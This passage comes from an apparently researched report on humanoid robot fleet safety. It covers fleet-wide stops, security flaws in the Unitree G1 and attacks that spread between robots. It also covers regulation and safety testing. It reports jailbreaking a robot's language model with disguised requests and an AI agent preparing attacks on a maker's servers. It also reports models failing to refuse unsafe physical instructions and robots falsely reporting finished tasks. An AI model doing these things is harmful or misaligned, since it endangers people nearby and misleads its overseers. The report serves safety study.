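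Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as having a power cut so that its cars send fewer requests. These measures should help in the next power cut, but they probably do little for a different kind of emergency, and they depend on the company being able to communicate with its cars.

### Independent controllers and mixed software

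A separate safety controller can limit the damage from a bad update if the update can't change that controller. If the update made the learned controller command a dangerous arm swing, the safety controller would still limit the arm's speed. The arms are a realistic place to start, because limits on the legs can upset the robot's balance.

The maker also has to protect the controller from new data. CrowdStrike's failure came from a data file that an unchanged program couldn't handle. If a robot's safety controller reads its speed limits from a file that the maker can replace over the network, an update can still disable the controller. Storing the limits in memory that only a technician can rewrite would be safer, although technicians would then have to visit 100,000 robots to correct an error. The maker therefore has a reason to keep the safety controller's program very short and test it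 more thoroughly than anything else on the robot.

Another approach is to run different software on different robots. If half the fleet always stays one version behind, a bad update reaches at most 50,000 robots. But that half also receives security fixes later, and a fault in both versions still affects the whole fleet.

Even software from separate teams can fail in the same situations. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some problems are hard for everybody. Robot controllers that different developers have trained on the same public recordings could similarly share gaps. Using robots from two makers in one building therefore offers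 some protection, but less than it would if their faults were independent.

### Fewer robots in one place

A cap on the number of robots in a building limits how many can fall or block an exit at the same moment, though it doesn't make any individual robot safer. A hospital could set the cap at the number of robots its night staff could move out of the corridors in five minutes. If four people are on duty and each pair needs two and a half minutes to move one robot, the cap would be four robots.

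A cap also reduces chain reactions. Suppose a stopped robot has a 30 percent chance of stopping each robot near it. With three robots nearby, each stop causes 0.9 more on average (r = 0.9), so one stop leads to an average of ten, including the first. With two nearby, r is 0.6 and the average falls by three quarters, to 2.5.

Cities have begun to use similar limits for cars. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports that San Francisco uses electronic boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events. The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. A useful rule for humanoids would also cap the number of robots per remote employee, since a building with only five robots may get no help if the employee responsible for them is also responsible for 500 others.

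The main argument against caps is that they cost money and may keep useful robots out of places that need them. If failures were mostly independent, a strict cap would bring little benefit. Makers could argue for higher caps by publishing how many of their failures happened together.

### Stopping a whole fleet from a distance

A maker can respond to a dangerous update by stopping the whole fleet remotely. It can't visit 100,000 robots, and owners may not notice the danger until someone gets hurt. But a system that can stop every robot is also a new shared cause of failure. If an employee sends the stop command by mistake once in 21 years, the system causes fleet-wide failures as often as the bad updates in the example above. An attacker who gained control of it could also stop every robot on purpose.

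A mistaken stop is mostly an inconvenience with a fixed machine, but stopping a fleet of two-legged robots can injure people even when the stop is correct, because some robots may fall. If 5 percent of the stops failed, as in the easier motions that Long and colleagues tested, 1,500 of the 30,000 robots on their feet would fall, 150 of them next to people. The real share might be lower, because many robots in shops are standing still. Even so, an immediate stop is worthwhile only if, in the time the robots would need to sit down, the fault would do more harm than those falls.

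The maker therefore needs more than one command. If the fault is minor, the robots can finish what they are doing and sit down within ten minutes. If robots are already hurting people, an immediate stop may be better despite the falls. The command to sit down should not depend on software that the update has changed, because the fault could then disable the command too.

The maker can also send the stop command in stages, for example to 1 percent of the fleet first and, if those robots stop safely, to the rest half a minute later. The delay would do little harm unless the fault is causing injuries every second. In Wuhan, if engineers did order the cars to stop, a trial on one or two cars would have shown that they stopped in moving traffic. Requiring a second employee to approve any command to more than a few hundred robots would also prevent some mistakes.

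A stop command doesn't clear robots from the area. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service at about 5:55 p.m., told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. But the city still received most of its reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m. A maker of humanlike robots would need local staff who can lift them out of the way, and enough people to answer the phone when many shops call at once.

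Some robots won't receive the command because they are offline or the network is down. When a robot loses contact, it would be safer to let it continue simple tasks for a few minutes and then sit down in its assigned place than to have it stop immediately. If every robot stopped immediately, a network failure would stop the whole fleet, as happened with Cruise's cars in 2022. Each robot also needs a stop control that people nearby can use without a network, so that shop staff can deal with the one in front of them while the maker decides what to do about the rest.

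## Attacks on fleets and deliberate misuse

An attacker can wait until thousands of robots are working among crowds, whereas a fault appears whenever conditions trigger it. An attack that works on one robot will probably work on every other robot with the same weakness. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici reviewed research on humanoid security in *SoK* (2025) and knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who attacked robots to test them. They found weaknesses in software and radio links, which could affect both machine-looking humanoids and androids.

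### What researchers found in the Unitree G1

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, September 2025) describes an examination of a Unitree G1's software, network traffic and Bluetooth connection. The robot protects its Bluetooth messages with a secret key, but Unitree put the same key into every unit of three humanoid models and two robot dog models, so extracting the key from one robot exposes them all. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) notes that each unit of Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot has its own key.

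The Bluetooth connection lets an owner enter the Wi-Fi settings. The robot's software did not properly check what it received, so an attacker within Bluetooth range, such as someone on the pavement outside a shop, could take full control of the robot's computer. The same computer runs the movement software, so the attacker could probably also make the robot fall or hit someone, although the paper describes no such test.

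The G1 also connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting. In a ten-minute recording, it sent them a status report every five minutes without notifying its operator. Each report included battery condition, body tilt, and the torque and temperature of every joint. The researchers argue that this breaks EU data protection law. No court has confirmed that, and joint temperatures are less obviously personal data than a recording of a visitor's voice.

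The evidence that the robot sends sound and video to these servers is weaker. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, claims in the abstract that it does, but the shorter paper with Makris and Finisterre says their limited inspection could not confirm it. The shorter paper also reports a data rate of about 1 megabit per second on one connection, over 8,000 times what the status reports would need. The extra traffic could be short bursts or some other kind of data. The robot's sound and video travelled unencrypted inside the local network, so someone with access to a shop's network could have intercepted both.

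The researchers also ran an AI agent on the robot's own computer. The agent mapped the maker's servers and prepared attacks on them, but the researchers stopped before logging in. A hijacked robot in a hospital could similarly give an attacker a starting point inside the hospital's network.

Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops the AI security tool that the paper recommends as a defence. Makris and Finisterre exploited the Bluetooth flaw in separate work, which makes that finding more credible. The paper describes the G1's security as the most mature its authors have seen in a commercial robot. Its comparison with the industry average lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets, which contradicts the finding about shared keys.

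The researchers told Unitree about the flaws before publishing. At the end of September 2025, Unitree said publicly that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them to users. Someone outside the company has to test updated robots to confirm that the flaws are gone, and owners have to install the update.

### What a security score measures

Surve and colleagues searched 530 papers, kept 89, and found 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences in them. They sorted these into seven layers: physical parts, sensing, data processing, communication between programs, decision-making, applications, and social interaction. The layers are useful because an attack can start in one and do damage in another. In one experiment, microsecond delays in data processing made OP3, a small humanoid, miss deadlines in its balance control and fall over. In another, small changes to a four-legged robot's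 tilt readings made it fall in 87 percent of trials. Many of the other attacks come from experiments on cars, drones or robot arms, so their effect on humanoids is an inference.

The review also scores robots by how well their defences cover these attacks:

severity = likelihood × impact

coverage = 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

score = sum of (severity × coverage) / sum of severities

Each e is the effectiveness of one defence against the attack, from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot faces two attacks, with severities of 0.4 and 0.1. Two defences are each half effective against the first attack, so its coverage is 75 percent. No defence works against the second, so its coverage is 0. The score is (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5, or 60 percent. This doesn't mean that 60 percent of attacks would fail, because an attacker can choose the second.

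| Robot | Score | Main weaknesses in the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digit (Agility Robotics) | 79.5% | poorly specified learning goals, interference with timing |
| G1 EDU (Unitree) | 48.9% | unauthorised access, tampering with running software, attacks on learned models |
| Pepper (SoftBank) | 39.9% | replayed messages, network overload, memory manipulation |

Surve and colleagues worked from public documents and did not attack the robots. They varied the inputs by up to 25 percent, which changed the scores by only a few points. This shows that the calculation is stable, but not that the inputs are right. The formula also assumes that defences work independently, so 35 defences that each stop only 5 percent of an attack would together count as 83 percent coverage, even if the same trick got past all of them.

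Surve and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank very different robots, because a robot with fewer functions can score higher simply by having fewer parts to attack. Mayoral-Vilches objects that the field has too few real attacks to base such a system on, and that hands-on tests reveal flaws that modeling does not. The G1's shared key supports this objection, since no maker would mention one in a data sheet. The scores are more useful as a checklist of what to test than as a measure of how safe a robot is.

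### How an attack could spread between robots

A hijacked robot may be able to use its own Bluetooth radio to attack another robot within range. Sabouri, in a survey of four-legged robots, reports that security researchers have demonstrated an attack that can spread this way. Unitree's humanoids had the same flaw as its robot dogs, so the danger probably applied to them as well.

Sabouri describes the spread as an epidemic on a network in which lines connect robots that are within range of each other. If a hijacked robot takes over each neighbour at a rate β and stays connected for a time T, the average number of new victims is

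R = n × (1 − e^(−βT))

where n is the number of vulnerable neighbours. The number e is about 2.718.

Suppose a compromised robot has six neighbours and takes over each at a rate of 0.1 a minute. If the operator isolates it after 10 minutes, it takes over an average of R = 6 × (1 − e⁻¹), or about 3.8, of them. If every new victim also had six fresh neighbours, the attacker would have taken over more than 1,000 robots after five rounds. If the operator isolates each robot after 1 minute, R is about 0.6 and the spread dies out after two or three robots on average. To keep R below 1, the operator has to isolate each robot within about 1 minute 50 seconds.

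An attack that spreads between nearby robots would soon run out of new robots to infect in a single building, because the robots there are near the same ones each day. Rented robots that move from one event to the next would spread it to new ones.

Sabouri's survey gives a much faster rate for the demonstrated attack, 0.1 to 0.5 per second under favourable conditions. At 0.1 per second, a compromised robot with six neighbours takes over about 3.8 of them even if the operator isolates it after 10 seconds. To keep R below 1, the operator would have to isolate it within 1.8 seconds.

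Sabouri proposes that in future systems an attack should reach at most one further robot within 30 seconds, and that the operator should isolate a hijacked robot within 10 seconds of detecting the attack. Nobody seems to have shown that a fleet can meet these targets. At the survey's own rates, isolation within 10 seconds would be too slow for a robot with six neighbours, even if detection were instant.

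Prevention therefore looks more promising than a fast reaction. A maker could turn off Bluetooth set-up once the robot is installed, or require someone to press a button on the robot before set-up can begin. Fixing the flaw in some robots also protects the others. With an R of 3.8, the spread would die out once about 74 percent of the robots had the fix. But releasing the fix slowly in stages gives an attacker more time.

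Isolating a robot should cut its radio links but leave its motors powered, because a robot that loses motor power can fall. Sabouri cites research in which uncontrolled falls ended in impacts about three times as fast as those of controlled descents, with about nine times the energy. An attacker who controls the robot's main computer could make it ignore an order to disconnect, so the radio needs a switch that this computer can't override.

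An attacker who takes over the maker's update server can reach every connected robot, however far apart the robots are. If the server also controls the staged rollout, the attacker can skip the stages. Robots can refuse updates that lack the maker's digital signature, but this works only if the maker keeps the signing key somewhere the attacker can't reach.

### Misuse by owners and strangers

People can also misuse a robot without breaking into it. Some robots use a language model to turn requests into actions. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get around this by disguising what they want. Researchers have done this with a robot dog. Sabouri lists their experiment among the few security studies of four-legged robots.

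Deciding which requests to refuse is also harder for a robot than for a chatbot, because carrying a bag to a door can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is in the bag. Limits on speed, force and permitted areas help because they apply regardless of the model's output.

People have already put weapons on robots, though the known examples are not humanoids. Mondaq mentions flamethrower-equipped robots on sale in the United States and machine guns mounted on robot dogs. In 2022 several makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, pledged not to arm their robots, but the pledge doesn't bind their customers. A humanoid could also pick up a kitchen knife or a hammer, so it would not need a mounted weapon to be dangerous.

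Several humanoids can be used to record people covertly. Surve and colleagues cite research that found ways to watch through Pepper's camera. They also cite a demonstration in which the security company IOActive remotely accessed the cameras and microphones of Pepper, UBTECH's Alpha 2 and the small humanoid NAO. An owner can record people without exploiting a security flaw, because the robot uses its cameras and microphones in normal operation. A bystander who mistakes an android for a person may not expect it to have a camera.

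A robot can also persuade people to break security rules. In one experiment cited by Surve and colleagues, Pepper followed people into secure areas and got every participant to plug in an unknown USB device. In another, participants disclosed sensitive information to the humanoid iCub and gambled their winnings when it encouraged them to. Both robots look like machines, so a robot can be persuasive even when people don't mistake it for a person. In a further study, a spoken warning before a risky request reduced compliance.

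Someone could use a humanoid to intimidate a person by having it follow them or block a doorway. The robot in Macau frightened passers-by, but that doesn't prove anyone intended it to.

Impersonating someone with an android is possible, but it is not an established crime. UBTECH plans to copy a chosen person's face and voice, which would provide much of what an impostor needs. But a stiff face and gait would give the android away at close range, and a mask or a cloned voice on the telephone costs far less. The danger is greater for someone with dementia who lives with an android copy of a relative, because whoever controls its voice could ask for money or personal details.

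### The Massachusetts bill

The Massachusetts Legislature's Bill H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would make it a crime to knowingly make, sell, own or operate a robot with a weapon. A first offence would carry 18 months to five years in prison. Using a robot to threaten to commit a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them would carry up to two and a half years, a fine of up to 1,000 dollars, or both. Victims could also sue. The bill's definition of a robot covers drones, robot dogs and humanoids.

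The US military, the state's National Guard and some defence contractors would be exempt, and the attorney general could allow certain uses in research, education and entertainment. Police could use armed robots for bomb disposal. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) says police could also use the robots against imminent threats, but the committee's text permits only destroying property when someone's life or safety is at risk.

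The bill fits robot dogs and drones better than humanoids. It defines a weapon as a device designed to threaten or injure, which probably excludes a kitchen knife in a humanoid's hand, although threatening someone with it would still be an offence. The ban on restraint has no exception for care, so it might cover a robot that holds a confused patient to prevent a fall. The bill has no rules for private owners who record people covertly or use an android to impersonate someone. It also doesn't require makers to secure their robots against attackers.

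Wessling (2025), in *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*, reports that Boston Dynamics and two robotics organisations testified in favour of the Senate version of the bill. Critics of such laws worry about their effect on police work. According to Mondaq, California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024 because he thought it would limit useful police robots too much.

The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1. In June 2026, that bill and its companion, Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), were before the Senate Committee on Ways and Means. It is unclear whether the Senate voted on either bill before the formal session was due to end on 31 July, so neither can be assumed to be law.

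### US restrictions on foreign-made humanoids

On 28 July 2026 the FCC, the US agency that authorises radio equipment, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of security risks, so new models can't get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States (FCC, 2026). The agency's fact sheet defines these devices as mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds. An android built abroad would therefore be covered whether or not it could pass for a person.

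The rule applies based on where a robot is produced, regardless of who owns the company. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the rule names no country but that observers widely understand it to target China. The Department of War can exempt particular robots, and The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out* reports that many non-Chinese suppliers were likely to get exemptions. Models already authorised can stay on sale, though the FCC can revoke their authorisation.

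Congress was working on a narrower ban for the military. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that the House had passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The bill was not yet law in late July.

The government argues that foreign governments or criminals could spy on Americans through networked robots or take control of the robots remotely. The G1 assessments support part of this argument, because the robot sent data to outside servers and a stranger nearby could take it over. They don't show that the Chinese government received any data or controlled any robot. Nvidia, a chip company that has a partnership with Unitree, says that data from the robots will remain in the United States, according to Daily Sabah's *US bans new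 Chinese robots, power inverters over security concerns*.

AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that Beijing accused the United States of protectionism. In an earlier version of that report, Chan (2026) cites a Morningstar analyst who said the ban protects American developers from price competition. The US decision openly gives an economic reason, dependence on foreign supply chains, alongside cybersecurity.

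A ban based on where a robot is made is a poor substitute for a security test, because it allows an American-made robot with the same shared key and Bluetooth flaw. Supporters can reply that a test covers only the software installed that day, and a maker under pressure from its government could change it later with an update. This is a good argument for controlling who can send updates, but the ban still lets makers update foreign-made robots already in use. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that authorised robots may keep receiving updates until at least 1 January 2029. Ending updates sooner would leave owners with flaws that the maker could otherwise fix.

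## Tests and approval before deployment

A security test covers only one way a humanoid can cause harm. Before a robot works among the public, its developer also needs evidence about falls, undetected pedestrians, dangerous instructions, network failures and people mistaking the robot for a person. No standard seems to set pass marks for all of these, so the criteria in the table are suggestions. The recognition test matters mainly for androids and clothed humanoids, while the others apply to any humanoid.

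| Test | Method | Pass criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops and falls | trigger a stop at the riskiest moment of each movement, including on wet floors and after a push | no fall in 300 stops per movement |
| Contact | strike force-measuring dummies of adults and children with each limb at working speed | every force below the limit for that body part |
| Detection | present children, wheelchair users and crowds, in poor light and partly hidden | no miss in 300 presentations of each group |
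| Dangerous instructions | mix dangerous, disguised and harmless requests on the real robot | none of 300 dangerous requests carried out, at least 95% of harmless ones completed |
| Security | let outside specialists attack the robot, its radio links and its update server | no takeover, and no secret key shared between robots |
| Network loss and restart | cut the network and lights for a whole group, then restore them | all robots seated clear of exits within two minutes, and none stands up beside a person |
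| Recognition | ask untrained passers-by what they saw, at set distances | at 3 metres, at least 95% recognise the robot and at most 5% call a person a robot |

A robot that fails one emergency stop in 100 would complete 300 in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 stops without a failure make a failure rate above 1 percent unlikely. One percent is a modest standard for an emergency stop, and showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 stops without a failure.

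### Falls, contact and detection

Long and colleagues found with the G1 that some movements are much harder to stop safely than others, so a developer has to test each movement separately. If a spinning kick can't pass, the developer can leave it out of the software for robots used in public places.

The technical report ISO/TR 23482-1 describes test methods for personal care robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, each manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment. This flexibility makes sense because the robots differ widely, but a manufacturer could leave out a test of the movement its robot handles worst. An outside laboratory should choose at least some of the tests.

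Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China's first six national standards for humanoids include a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. With the same force limit and stiffness as before, the spring model gives a slightly lower limit, about 0.40 metres per second for an average 66-kilogram humanoid. The recommended speed is therefore roughly right for a collision while walking, but it doesn't limit the force of a fall.

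The same standards require a robot to grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90 percent of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85 percent. E Lei, who led the drafting of one part, describes these figures as minimums. They measure whether a robot is useful. A robot that hands out 100 hot drinks a day and just meets the 90 percent figure could fumble ten, so a safety test would need a much stricter limit for loads that can hurt someone.

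Tests should report detection rates separately for each group. Suppose a robot detects all of 10,000 adults but misses 10 of 100 children. It misses only about 0.1 percent of people overall, but 10 percent of the children. The test should include children who run, crouch or wear costumes, and wheelchair users seen from behind. It should also check what the robot does after detecting someone, because it may still fail to stop.

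### Dangerous instructions

A robot that takes spoken requests has to recognise danger and then decline or choose a safer action. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark mainly tests whether AI models recognise danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents its second version, which is based on US emergency-room reports and safety rules for industrial robots. This version has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each image paired with a physical limit such as the weight a robot can lift.

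On average, three leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3 percent of the time. They did worse when they had to judge actions or watch videos. The best score for predicting whether an action would raise or lower the risk was 74 percent. When models had to point to objects that a robot could safely handle, they broke the stated limit in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases.

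Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. A child running at 2 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time. Smaller models, which can run on the robot itself, generally scored lower. A maker should therefore test both the model the robot uses offline and the larger one on a server.

Companies have since replaced these models. *ARC* (2026), a paper proposing a way to govern deployed robots, reports that Google introduced a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 model on 30 July 2026. Other companies' current models seem to have no detailed public scores on it. *ARC* argues that such a benchmark can't certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. This objection supports the paper's case for its own scheme, but it is sound, because a model's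 score doesn't measure the motors and balance software that carry out the model's decisions.

A more recent study, *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), tested whether six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would refuse unsafe instructions on a real two-armed robot. Each model received four instructions, with 20 trials of each. One instruction amounted to stabbing a baby doll, and four of the six models refused it in most trials. The other three were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver into a toaster, and a lithium power bank into a pot of water. No model refused any of these in more than one of the 20 trials.

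Twenty trials are enough to establish a failure this large. A model that refused half of all such requests would refuse at most one in 20 only about once in 50,000 tests. But if a model had refused all 20, its true refusal rate could still be as low as about 86 percent. Showing that a robot is safe therefore takes a longer test than showing that it is unsafe.

A robot that refuses everything would pass a test that measures only refusals, so developers also have to include harmless requests. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reports that a planning system blocked every attack in a 70-case benchmark and completed all 40 harmless instructions. This is a good sign, but with only 40 instructions, the true false-refusal rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

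Physical trials can themselves be dangerous. Leet and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which a system based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra damaged the hardware and eventually forced the tests to stop. *LEASH* (2026) tested models for hazards in simulation and on a real robot arm, but it tested GPT-6 Luna only in simulation because the model had moved unpredictably in preliminary trials. For a developer seeking approval, such an exclusion should count as a failed test. *LEASH* also ran each physical task only once, so it can't show how often a hazard would recur.

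*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends reporting the number of repetitions, the confidence intervals, and any help people gave the robot. It also recommends fixing the test conditions in advance when a result is meant to justify giving a robot more responsibility. Otherwise a developer could run 20 versions of a test and publish only the one with the best result. The paper adds that robots often report finishing a task when they haven't, so the outcome needs a separate judge.

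A robot that scores well on refusal tests still needs other protections. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about whether an action is safe to separate systems that avoid collisions. Testers should switch the layers off one at a time, because a good collision system can hide the fact that the model keeps sending dangerous movement commands.

### Security, lost networks and recognition

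A percentage is a poor pass mark for security, because an attacker needs only one weakness. Outside specialists should get the robot, its manuals and a fixed period, such as six weeks, to try to take control of it from the pavement, over the local network and through the update server. If they succeed, the maker fixes the flaw and they try again. The test should also cover a robot that has been switched off for a year and missed every update in that time.

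A developer needs a group of robots in one hall for the network test, because robots that behave well alone may choose the same place to sit. Testers should cut the network connection while some of the robots are on stairs, carrying loads or nearly out of battery.

Restoring the connection can cause a second failure. Suppose a maker's servers can log in 50 robots a second. If 100,000 robots reconnect after a power cut and each tries again every 10 seconds, the servers receive 10,000 requests a second, 200 times what they can handle. If each robot instead waits a random time of up to an hour before trying, the average falls to 28 a second. The maker can test this with simulated robots, but has to use real ones to check that robots in a dark corridor don't all stand up at once.

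The recognition test should use passers-by, including older people and children, who do not know in advance that it involves robots. If they recognise 95 percent of robots and mistake 5 percent of people for robots, then d′, a measure of how well they tell the two apart, is about 3.3. If all 59 people tested recognise the robot, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of similar people would fail to. The test should also include the robot lying down without power, because someone who mistakes it for a person could call an ambulance.

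### What a clean record can prove

Passing these tests would still not show how often the robot seriously injures someone in ordinary use. For that, a developer has to count injuries over many hours near people. If serious injuries happen at a constant rate λ per hour, independently of each other, the chance of seeing none in n hours is

P(no injuries) = e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent:

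e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the robots run for n hours without a serious injury, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of serious injuries is below about 3/n per hour. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours takes 3 million hours without one. For example, 1,000 robots could each run for 3,000 hours, which would take just over a year at 8 hours a day.

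A rate of one per million hours sounds low, but a large fleet accumulates hours quickly. At that rate, 100,000 robots working 8 hours a day would cause

100,000 × 8 / 1,000,000 = 0.8 serious injuries a day

or about 290 a year. The true rate could be far lower, because 3/n is only an upper limit. But the test couldn't tell a regulator whether the fleet would cause 290 injuries a year or three.

The test can also reject a good robot. One with a true rate of one injury per 10 million hours would have a 26 percent chance of injuring someone during the 3 million hours. After one injury, the developer needs about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim. Regulators should agree on rules for extending the test before it starts, or a developer may be tempted to classify the injury as minor.

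The calculation assumes that test conditions resemble those of later use. Hours in a quiet warehouse are weak evidence of safety on a shopping street in December. The calculation also assumes that injuries are independent, so it can't rule out a shared fault that appears on one date or during a power cut.

Testing near people also exposes them to the risk being measured. If the true rate were 10 injuries per million hours, a 3-million-hour test would cause about 30. Developers can reduce this problem by counting milder events, such as unplanned contacts. If one unplanned contact in 1,000 led to a serious injury, 3,000 hours without one would support the same claim of one injury per million hours. But nobody knows that ratio for humanoids, and it probably differs between a brush with an arm and a fall. Until makers have enough injury data to check the ratio, contacts are best used as an early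 warning.

### Why an update reopens the question

The 3 million hours are evidence only about the software version that ran during them. If the maker retrains the learned controller, the robot may behave differently in situations that the old version handled well. If a new version arrives every 15 days, 1,000 robots working 8 hours a day record 120,000 hours on each version. That is only enough to show that the rate is below about 25 per million hours.

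A fleet of 100,000 robots would pass 3 million hours in less than four days, but the whole fleet would have to run the new version among the public to gather evidence that quickly.

After an update, measurements of how far the robot reaches when it falls stay valid if its body hasn't changed, and so do tests of a separate safety controller that the update can't alter. The maker can then repeat the behavioural tests. If they cover 20 movements with 300 stops each, at one stop every two minutes, they take 200 robot-hours, or less than a day with ten robots. That is practical for every change to the controller, though not for an urgent security fix. Such a fix should change as little as possible, so that the maker can justify a shorter test.

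### Simulation, staged permits and safety cases

Simulation can cover more situations than any physical test. A thousand computers, each simulating a robot at ten times real speed, would produce 3 million robot-hours in 12.5 days. Simulation can also repeat events too dangerous to stage, such as a child running under a falling robot. But simulated hours can't replace real ones in the 3/n formula unless the simulation accurately models the relevant physics and human behaviour. Sun and colleagues found that their monitor's accuracy changed with the grip of the simulated floor, so simulation results may not hold on types of floor that the developers forgot to include.

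One of China's six new standards specifies a shared simulation platform on which different companies' robots face the same scenes under the same rules, which should make their results comparable. The main danger is that developers will train their robots on the published scenes, so testers need to keep some scenes secret and compare a sample of the simulated results with results from physical tests.

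A staged permit allows a few robots at first and more as the evidence grows. The cap can follow from the record:

N = a / (h × λ)

where N is the number of robots, a is the highest number of serious injuries a day that the regulator will risk, h is each robot's daily hours and λ is the upper limit on the injury rate. Suppose the regulator accepts at most one injury in 100 days, so a is 0.01, and the robots work 8 hours a day. After 100,000 clean hours, λ is 30 per million and the cap is 41 robots. After 3 million clean hours, the cap is 1,250.

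If the fleet always runs at its cap and nobody is seriously hurt, the cap doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the fleet would take about 3.6 years to grow from 1,250 robots to 100,000. One injury or a major change to the controller would slow this growth. Makers that want to ship tens of thousands of units in 2027 would object, but the cap rises gradually because a short record is weak evidence of safety.

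A safety case is a written argument that a robot is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The main claim could be that one model with one software version is safe enough in a shopping centre with two trained staff and at most five robots. Narrower claims support the main one, for example that the robot sits down when it loses its connection, and test results support the narrower claims. The developer also has to list its assumptions. If one of them is that staff keep children behind a barrier, an inspector can visit to check.

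A safety case can miss dangers because its writer usually wants it to succeed. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the writers had assumed the aircraft was safe. A reviewer whom the robot's maker can't dismiss should therefore look for reasons the safety case might be wrong.

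### Standards and their gaps

The international standards divide robots by workplace, and a humanoid in a shop fits none of the published ones well.

| Standard | What it covers | Latest known status | Main gap for public humanoids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | industrial robots and their work cells | published 2025 | Part 1 excludes service robots that the public can reach |
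| ISO/CD 25785-1 | self-balancing robots in industry | committee draft, June 2026 | excludes places open to the public |
| ISO 13482:2014 | personal care robots | published | predates today's humanoids |
| ISO 13482 revision | service robots in homes and businesses | final draft, June 2026 | no limits or test methods, according to one critic |
| ISO/WD 25874 | requirements shared by industrial and service robots | working draft | general by design |
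| IEC 63682 | household robots | draft, January 2026 | homes and similar places only |

The most relevant draft for walking robots is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, so it would not cover some show robots even in those workplaces.

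According to ISO's original proposal, industry needed the standard because the rules for driverless trucks exclude self-balancing machines and those for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea (*휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028. The experts defined its scope by balance because they found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt the standard in Europe.

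ISO points to its standard 13482 for robots in shops and homes. Pericle Salvini and colleagues argued in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (2021) that the 2014 edition had gaps for robots in public places, and they called for a new standard. ISO's revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, partly addresses this by covering commercial as well as personal uses. It reached the final-draft stage in July 2025, according to ISO's project record, and was still awaiting approval in June 2026.

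IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks the revision is still too weak because it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The lack of limits is the most serious problem, because without a numerical limit, two laboratories can test the same robot and disagree about whether it passed. ISO already publishes test methods separately, but makers choose which ones to use. Enforcement is a job for governments, since an ISO standard isn't binding until a law or contract requires it.

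The draft standards that extend beyond factory robots are at an earlier stage. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* is meant to set common rules for industrial and service robots, and notes that people of any age or ability may use a service robot. BSI has circulated a draft of a separate standard for household robots, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026).

In a study for the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller found three areas that standards don't yet cover well: classifying humanoids, measuring their stability and guiding their interaction with people. They propose that ASTM, an American standards body, develop test methods, that IEEE define performance measures and that ISO set safety thresholds. This division is sensible, but ISO's thresholds can't be used until there is an agreed way to measure against them, so a delay at one body would hold up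 the others. The Robot Report points out that the study was never meant to be a standard itself.

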